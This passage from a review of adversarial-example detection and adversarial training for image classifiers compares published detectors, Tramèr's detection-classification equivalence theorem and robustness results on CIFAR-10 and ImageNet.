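| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 2 | 0.950–0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 8 | 0.789–0.955 |
| Restricted ImageNet, dogs only | 5 | 0.969–0.972 |

The last row is a rare result for a large-image detector under direct attack. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet classes into broader categories, and its dog category covers 118 of them. Yin and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on attacks of 40 iterations. The score hardly changed when they attacked the detector with up to 200 iterations. Roth and colleagues had fooled ordinary ImageNet classifiers almost every time with a limit of only two pixel-value steps, so five is a demanding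 limit.

Yin and colleagues validated only the dog detector on ImageNet, because of the computation required, and did not test it together with a classifier. Detectors for the 1,000 original classes would also have to separate similar breeds, which the dog detector does not. Similarity between classes probably matters a great deal, since the score on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 for cats and 0.96 for cars.

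The step size of the training attack also affected the detector's robustness. Yin and colleagues trained two versions of a CIFAR-10 detector against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 2. The attacks moved each value by 0.5 at a time for one version and by 1 for the other. The version trained with steps of 1 scored slightly higher at first, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.987. Under an attack with steps of 0.1, its AUROC fell to 0.885, while the other version's was 0.989. Yin and colleagues think that larger steps produce essentially noisy images, which are too easy to separate from genuine ones to teach the detector much.

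### Attacking the whole system

Yin and colleagues built two systems from the detectors. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the label. The generative system uses the detectors alone, choosing the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejecting the image if that score is low.

Yin and colleagues measured how far an informed attacker had to move an image to get past the generative system when its threshold was set to reject 5% of genuine images. On MNIST the mean L2 distance was 5.65 for their best detectors, against 3.68 for the randomised scheme in the 2017 retest, which they treat as the best earlier detector. Attacked digits also began to show features of the digit the attacker was aiming for. On CIFAR-10 the distance was 1.5, against 1.1 for the best earlier detector. They warn that these distances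 are imprecise, because the smallest change that works was hard to find with their attack.

They also claim a performance guarantee against attackers who stay within the limit on the change. The guarantee would follow if each training attack found the true maximum, but the attacks only approximate it, and the step-size experiment shows how misleading an approximation can be.

Tramèr and colleagues retested this defence because its inventors seemed to have done everything right, and at first they expected it to withstand their attacks. They then found a flaw in the informed attack on the integrated system. After fooling the classifier, that attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier labelled an altered image of a cat "dog" but the frog detector had the highest wrong score, the attack would keep raising the frog score, even though the system uses only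 the dog detector's score.

Their replacement attack picks one target class, fools the classifier into choosing it, and then raises that class's detector score. It repeats this for every wrong class, taking 100 gradient steps for each, and keeps the best result. They ran it on the released CIFAR-10 detectors with changes limited to eight pixel-value levels and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| System | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
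|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

Robust accuracy is roughly the share of images for which the attack fails. The generative system probably does better because the attacker has to push the target class's score above the true class's, whereas the integrated system relies on an undefended classifier that is easy to fool.

A robust accuracy of 37% is lower than adversarial training with correct labels achieves, but far better than that of the 2017 detectors, which failed completely. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so the remaining robustness is probably real. Training against the current detector therefore helps, but much less than the inventors' own test suggested.

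Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that the shortfall arises because each detector is not trained on attacked images of its own class. For example, training keeps the other detectors' scores low on an attacked cat, but doesn't keep the cat detector's score high. The researchers propose training every detector on every attacked image.

A defender would need 1,000 detectors for full ImageNet. The integrated system would run only one of them per image, but the generative system would run them all. Even with ten classes, the generative system was about ten times slower than an ordinary classifier.

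### A separate cluster for adversarial images

Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) examined how a classifier's last layer represents adversarial images in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*. On MNIST, images of the other nine digits, altered so that the classifier would label them as 3s, formed a cluster of their own. That cluster overlapped the one for genuine 3s, so a detector that measures distance from the genuine cluster could not separate the two.

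Their remedy is a network that turns each image into a point, with a fixed centre for each class. The nearest centre gives the label. The network flags the image as adversarial if its point lies farther than a threshold $\tau$ from that centre. They set $\tau$ so that the network rejects 1% of genuine images.

Each training round begins with an attack that pulls images towards the nearest wrong centre. What happens next depends on the outcome:

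- If the altered image lands within the threshold of a wrong class, the attack has succeeded, and the image goes into an extra adversarial cluster with its own centre.
- If it doesn't, the attack has failed, and the image keeps its original label.

Training then updates the network's weights to move every image towards its assigned centre. Successful attacks can become rare as training proceeds, so Joe and colleagues average successful and failed attacks separately to keep the failures from outweighing the successes.

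This is a version of Grosse and colleagues' extra class in which membership changes between training rounds. An altered image may belong to the adversarial cluster in one round and to its original class in the next, once the network resists that attack. The extra cluster is used only to shape the network during training, because the finished detector measures only distances from the centres of the genuine classes.

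To test whether the cluster helps, Joe and colleagues trained a second network, keeping the original label on every altered image. They also turned TRADES, a form of adversarial training, into a detector by rejecting images that it classified with low confidence. The table shows how often informed attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false alarm rate. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values.

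| Limit on the change | With adversarial cluster | Without it | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 82% |
| L2, 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 74% |
| L1, 50 | 72% | 94% | 99% |
| L0, 20 | 53% | 60% | 64% |

The extra cluster helped against every kind of change on CIFAR-10. The method matched TRADES on changes within the limit used in training (0.03 in L-infinity norm) and beat it on larger or different kinds of change, where all the methods did badly. On MNIST, the extra cluster made the classifier more vulnerable to an attack that altered a few pixels, which succeeded 45% of the time with the cluster and 12% without it.

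The test is more credible because the method uses the same distance to choose the label and to decide whether to reject the input, so the attacker only has to reduce one quantity rather than balance two aims. Joe and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 attack steps and kept the worst result over several step sizes.

But some of their figures suggest that the attacks were too weak. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.4, the attacks succeeded 85% of the time against an undefended network and 94% against one with adversarial training. The undefended network is very unlikely to be the more robust of the two, so the attacks probably missed adversarial examples that would have fooled it. They may also have missed some that would have beaten the new detector. The experiments covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they give no evidence about ImageNet.

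### An extra class with a guarantee

All these results are only as good as the attacks behind them. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues combined the extra class with a proof that no attack within a given limit can succeed. Baharlouei and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, explain the condition. Let $Z_y$ be the logit of the true class, $Z_a$ the logit of the extra class and $Z_k$ that of any wrong class. The network is safe on an image $x$ if

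$$\max\big\{Z_y(x+\delta),\; Z_a(x+\delta)\big\} > Z_k(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every wrong class } k \text{ and every } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

In words, every allowed change leads to either the right label or the extra class. Both outcomes are safe, and different changes to the same image may lead to different outcomes. With logits of 4 for the true class, 1 for the extra class and 3 for a wrong class, the network labels the image correctly. If a change turns these into 2, 5 and 4, the network flags the image.

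Grosse and colleagues had counted successes the same way in 2017, but only for the altered images their attacks produced. A certificate covers every image within the limit, so it holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how well they search.

The training loss is a weighted sum of three parts. The first is the worst-case loss for the correct label. The second is also a worst-case loss, but it uses the smaller of the losses for the correct label and the extra class. The third is the ordinary loss on genuine images, which is essential because a network that put every image in the extra class would satisfy the safety condition perfectly but be useless. A certified score therefore means little without the accuracy on genuine images.

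The method proves the condition using interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$ from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. The unit's output is 0.6 for the original image and can move by at most $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The next layer starts from these ranges. If the final ranges still put the true or the extra class ahead of every wrong class, the image has a certificate.

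The ranges are wider than necessary because they are calculated as if units were independent, even when the same pixels affect them. The excess width tends to build up from layer to layer, so an image can fail to get a certificate even though no attack on it exists. Baharlouei and colleagues note that the method also needs these bounds during training to give non-trivial results. The deep networks used for ImageNet are a hard case for such bounds, and Joe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the computation needed for training or testing kept many certified methods from scaling to practical use.

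Baharlouei and colleagues extend the method to several extra classes. The safety condition stays the same, except that the highest logit among the extra classes replaces $Z_a$. Using several classes may help because an ordinary last layer assigns each class a single convex region of feature space. Altered images of cats and trucks may lie far apart in that space, and several extra classes can cover them with separate regions.

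In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) studied two-class problems in which the classifier has an extra option, to decline to answer. They proved that any gain in robustness reduces performance on unaltered inputs, regardless of which inputs the classifier abstains on. Their numerical tests on MNIST showed the same trade-off with more than two classes.

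### A companion for every class

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) aimed to ease a similar trade-off in adversarial training. They compared four versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that, for more than 80% of test images, an attack fooled either all four resulting networks or none. They concluded that requiring networks to give altered images their original labels is too strict for some images.

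The DUCAT method gives each original class a companion "dummy" class, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". Each training label is split between the two, with most of the weight on "cat" for a genuine image of a cat and on "dummy cat" for an altered one. For example, a genuine image might have a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dummy cat", and an altered one the reverse. In use, the system converts a prediction of "dummy cat" back to "cat".

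The dummy classes derive from the 2017 extra class. When an image lands in one, the system treats this as a possible sign of attack but still returns a label instead of rejecting the image. The main results are therefore accuracy figures, not detection and false alarm rates.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version without split labels, assigning genuine images only to the original classes and altered ones only to the dummy classes. This resembles the 2017 design, except that training keeps generating new attacks. The network did extremely well against the ten-step attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack. It had overfitted to one kind of attack, even though every round of training attacked its current version.

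With split labels, the method did better. The table shows its effect when added to standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Image size | Accuracy on genuine images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 82.9% → 88.8% | 46.7% → 58.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 56.6% → 70.7% | 25.0% → 25.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 46.3% → 56.2% | 17.1% → 18.7% |

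The robustness figures should be read with caution, because AutoAttack at its default settings may not suit this defence. If an attack treats the twenty outputs as separate classes, raising "dummy cat" above "cat" for an image of a cat counts as a success, even though the system converts the answer back to "cat". Grosse and colleagues' fast-gradient-sign test had a similar weakness, because it could push images into the outlier class.

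An informed attacker would merge each pair of outputs into one score, $\max(Z_k, Z_{C+k})$ for class $k$ out of $C$, and attack the merged scores. The rule is simple, and anyone who knows it can build it into the attack, though Wang and colleagues expect the conversion to hinder real attackers because it happens outside the network. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2020 that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defence, and that AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to many defences that detect adversarial examples.

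Tiny-ImageNet has much smaller images and far fewer classes (200) than full ImageNet. Adding dummy classes to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by less than two points on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes. On those two datasets, most of the benefit was better accuracy on genuine images.

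## Detection compared with correct classification, 2021 to 2026

On CIFAR-10, the best system of Yin and colleagues was less robust than a classifier adversarially trained with correct labels. This result is odd if detection is easier than correct classification, as researchers have largely assumed.

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a system that detects changes of up to a given size can, in principle, be used to build a classifier that correctly labels images with changes of up to half that size.

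### From a detector to a classifier

Detection has an advantage when an attack can make images of different classes identical. On MNIST, an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey. A detector can reject the grey image, but a classifier has to give it a single label, which will be wrong for about nine digits in ten.

To measure this advantage, let $f$ be a classifier and its detector taken together. Given an image, $f$ returns either a label or $\bot$, which means that it rejects the image. For a genuine image $x$ with true label $y$, $f$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if

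$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon.$$

Without the first condition, a system that rejected every image would count as robust. The robust accuracy of $f$ is the share of genuine images on which $f$ is robust.

Tramèr builds a second classifier $g$ that has no option to reject. Given an image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

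1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts the image, return its label.
2. If $f$ rejects it, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The theorem is that the robust accuracy of $g$ at distance $\epsilon/2$ is at least as high as that of $f$ at distance $\epsilon$.

For the proof, take a picture $x$ of a dog on which $f$ is robust at $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be "dog", because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search begins. It is certain to find something, because the original picture $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

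$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of the dog picture, where $f$ returns only "dog" or $\bot$. Since $f$ accepts $x'$, it returns "dog", and $g$ gives the right answer.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that can detect up to $n$ errors in a message can correct up to $n/2$ of them, by choosing the valid message closest to the one received. The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms do. It doesn't cover stickers on a picture, because researchers usually measure a sticker by the size of the block of pixels it covers, which doesn't obey the inequality.

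Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier $h$ robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector. The detector runs $h$ on $\hat{x}$ and searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that $h$ labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects $\hat{x}$. Otherwise, it returns the label. An attacker who moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ can't make this detector return a wrong label, because $h$ would have to give that label everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including at the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so $h$ labels it correctly.

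In the converse, the new detector rejects a genuine photograph whenever a small change could alter its label, so it raises many false alarms unless $h$ is very robust.

### What an impractical classifier is good for

Nobody can run $g$ on real photographs with a guarantee of success. If $\epsilon/2$ is two steps on the 8-bit scale, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image can take up to five levels, and the number of images to search has more than 105,000 digits. A gradient method could search for an accepted image without checking them all, but it might fail to find one even if one exists.

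If the detector were not robust, the search could also fail by returning an accepted image with the wrong label. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found such images close to the originals for every detector they tested. Only the theorem's assumption that the detector is robust rules out this failure.

Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to test whether claims about a detector are plausible. The classifier $g$ needs no training images beyond those used for $f$, only more computing power when it labels an image. There is some evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new images. If a detector's reported results imply a $g$ far more robust than any known classifier, either its inventors have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification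 or the results are wrong.

Tramèr acknowledges that this step is a judgement about current methods. Someone may yet find a way to gain robustness by using more computation for each image. A practical detector could then exist where an equally robust classifier would be too slow to use.

### The claims of fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For those with only published error rates, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting three numbers from 100%: the classifier's error rate on genuine images, the false alarm rate and the share of adversarial images missed. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. By the theorem, this detector could be converted into a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached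 10% at that distance.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best one known. The table shows three detectors from earlier sections and all five that he examined on ImageNet. The five are feature squeezing and the detectors by Hendrycks and Gimpel, Ma and Liu, Jha and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Detector | Largest change | Robust accuracy implied by the reported results | Best classifier at half that change, 2021 |
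|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | L-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Feature squeezing | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
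| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The figures are inflated mainly because most of these researchers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats such results as estimates of what the worst possible attack could do, which is fair to researchers who claimed general robustness. A claim to stop only uninformed attackers doesn't imply a better classifier, and the theorem doesn't contradict it.

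The test can also show that an informed attack is weak. Raghuram and colleagues did attack their detector directly, and on MNIST they allowed an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often swap a 3 for a genuine 7. The detector's reported results still implied a robust accuracy of at least 74%, so the attack must have failed to find such swaps.

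Passing the test is only weak evidence that a detector works. The noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues passed because its 66% is below the 79% that a classifier had reached at half the distance, but Hosseini and colleagues had already defeated it with a better attack.

Results from systems with a mathematical guarantee give the theorem some support. On CIFAR-10, the certified system of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which has an extra class for rejecting inputs, reached 37% certified accuracy at 8/255, close to the 39% of a certified classifier without that class at 4/255. The figures were 32% with the extra class at 16/255 and 33% without it at 8/255. With the methods of the time, the option to reject let systems withstand changes about twice as large at similar accuracy, as the theorem would suggest.

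### Applying the theorem to an ImageNet detector

Ozbulak and colleagues' best detector caught 97% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones. The classifier it protected, an ordinary ResNet-50, labels about 76% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly. Subtracting the classifier's 24% error and the detector's 1% and 3% errors from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of 72%.

If this figure held for every possible change of up to eight steps per value, the theorem would imply that an ImageNet classifier exists with 72% robust accuracy at four steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, using a far larger network and more than a billion training images. It would be very surprising if a detector trained on altered copies of 50,000 photographs had matched that result.

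But the detection rates that Ozbulak and colleagues reported don't measure worst-case robustness, so even if correct, they imply nothing about robust classification. Their 97% is an average over images from four attacks, none of which tried to fool the detector. Under the theorem, a photograph counts as a failure if even one harmful change within the limit goes undetected. They also didn't report how large the changes in their test images were, so there is no $\epsilon$ to put into the theorem.

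### Adversarial training on ImageNet, 2016 to 2023

At first, adversarial training did not work even with large images and a large dataset. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet using 50 machines. They replaced half of the 32 images in each machine's batch with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels. They made these by taking a single gradient step of random size towards the class the network considered least likely. The table compares the resulting network with an ordinary one, and gives the limits on pixel changes in steps on the 8-bit scale.

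| Attack in the test | Training | No attack | Limit of 2 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| One step | adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Iterative | adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 1.5% |

The network was almost as accurate against the kind of attack used in training as it was on genuine photographs, but hardly better than an ordinary network against the iterative version of that attack. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

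Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on images altered by the single-step fast gradient sign method became more accurate on altered images than on genuine ones. They explain that this attack uses the true label to change the picture in a simple, predictable way, so the network learns to infer the label from the change. They call this label leaking. It disappeared when they used iterative attacks, presumably because the changes were more varied. The effect is further evidence that networks can easily learn the patterns in single-step changes, which may also be why so many detectors did well on them.

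According to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), nobody had scaled adversarial training with PGD, the standard iterative attack, to ImageNet before that paper. Its experiments used 53 machines and batches of 1,600 images.

Researchers now usually report robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, or four steps on the 8-bit scale. In 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* claimed a record of 38.61% for the Swin-B network after only ten passes over the training images. By 2023, other researchers had reached 56.2% with Swin-B and 59.6% with the larger Swin-L, using only ImageNet's 1.28 million images but making about 300 passes over them. The gain can't be due to more or larger photographs, because the dataset was the same. Longer training may not explain all of it either, because the recipes also differed in other ways.

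Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to a network's design, especially to the layers that first process the image, also significantly affected robustness. They remarked that researchers knew much less about adversarial training on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### Training on a billion images

Wang and colleagues then increased the size of the dataset, the size of the network and the length of training together. To limit the computation, they divided training into two stages. In the long first stage, the network trains on images shrunk to, for example, 112 × 112 pixels and altered by a one-step attack. In the short second stage, it trains on 224 × 224 images altered by a three-step attack. In both stages, the attacks target the current version of the network.

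Pictures collected from the web have captions instead of class labels, so adversarial training uses the caption in place of the correct label. A text network that stays fixed during training turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to produce a matching list for the picture. The attack alters the picture to spoil the match, and training teaches the image network to match the caption despite the change.

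The table shows accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers, listed from smallest to largest. The third column counts an image each time the network processes it.

| Network | Training images | Images seen | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 55.0% |
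| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | with ImageNet-21K, about 13 million | 0.29 billion | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | with ImageNet-21K, about 13 million | 0.83 billion | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | with ImageNet-21K, about 13 million | 0.83 billion | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | with LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.6 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | with DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 68.2% |

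Training on ten times as many different photographs raised robustness by only 1.1 percentage points when the length of training stayed the same. Longer training on the larger set added another 2.2 points. Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H slightly lowered robustness on ImageNet alone, but raised it by 2.2 points on the larger set. More data therefore helped mainly by making longer training and larger networks worthwhile. The last two rows change several things at once, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the number of images.

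The largest network, with about a billion parameters, correctly labelled 83.9% of unaltered photographs and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Training it took about 15 times as much computation as training Swin-L, the previous record holder.

The network's robustness extended to kinds of change it had not trained on. The training attack limited only the L-infinity norm, but robust accuracy was 70.4% for changes with an L2 norm of up to 2 and 46.7% for changes with an L1 norm of up to 75. Both figures were at least about 13 points above the previous best for networks trained this way. By contrast, many of the detectors trained on one kind of attack had failed on another.

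Image size mattered less than one might expect. About 99% of the images processed during the record network's training measured only 84 × 84 pixels. But in a test with ViT-B, leaving out the brief second stage, which combined larger images with a stronger attack, cut accuracy under attack from 52.5% to 39.3%. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### The best current figures

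*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using synthetic images for training. The abstract does not state the norm or limit, so 71.0% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255 remains the most reliable benchmark. Even at identical limits, a half-point difference would be too small to rank the two methods, because chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.6 points on the 5,000 photographs that Wang and colleagues used for the test.

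The public leaderboard for robust classifiers lags behind these results. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench, with robust accuracies between 26% and 64% at 4/255. Scores also depend on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested one of the leaderboard's networks on 1,000 photographs and found 48.4% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

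AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, RobustBench lists one model whose robust accuracy drops from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. The top-ranked model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The paper predicts that robustness on CIFAR-10 will grow slowly with scale and level off at around 90%.

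Scores for classifiers trained with generated images also warrant some caution. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether these images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate the scores.

### What scale could do for a detector

Better network designs and data do not by themselves make ordinarily trained classifiers robust. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. The gains on ImageNet came from attacking the current network throughout training and having enough computing power to do this for a long time.

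Ozbulak and colleagues, by contrast, trained their detectors on a fixed set of adversarial images. The closest parallel in adversarial training is the 2016 network of Kurakin and colleagues, which was also trained on many large photographs. It did very well on the attack used in its training, but a stronger attack then defeated it. More images from fixed attacks might help a detector recognise those attacks more reliably, but the success of Wang and colleagues gives no reason to think that this would stop an informed attacker.

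A detector trained against its own attacker at that scale might be much more robust. The nearest attempt is Yin and colleagues' dog detector, which covered one broad category. If detection keeps its factor-of-two advantage, such a system for all of ImageNet might reach about 71% robust accuracy at eight steps. A much higher figure would be as surprising as a classifier reaching that same figure at four steps.

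Bunzel found that the 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on genuine photographs than ordinary models with the same design. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% lowers accuracy by about one point, so someone who expects only uninformed attackers would lose less accuracy by using a detector.

A detector built from a robust classifier by Tramèr's second construction also has a serious drawback. The record network labels 83.9% of genuine photographs correctly but only 71.0% under attack, so a change of at most four steps turns a correct label into a wrong one for about 13% of photographs. The detector would have to reject all of these, even if unaltered.
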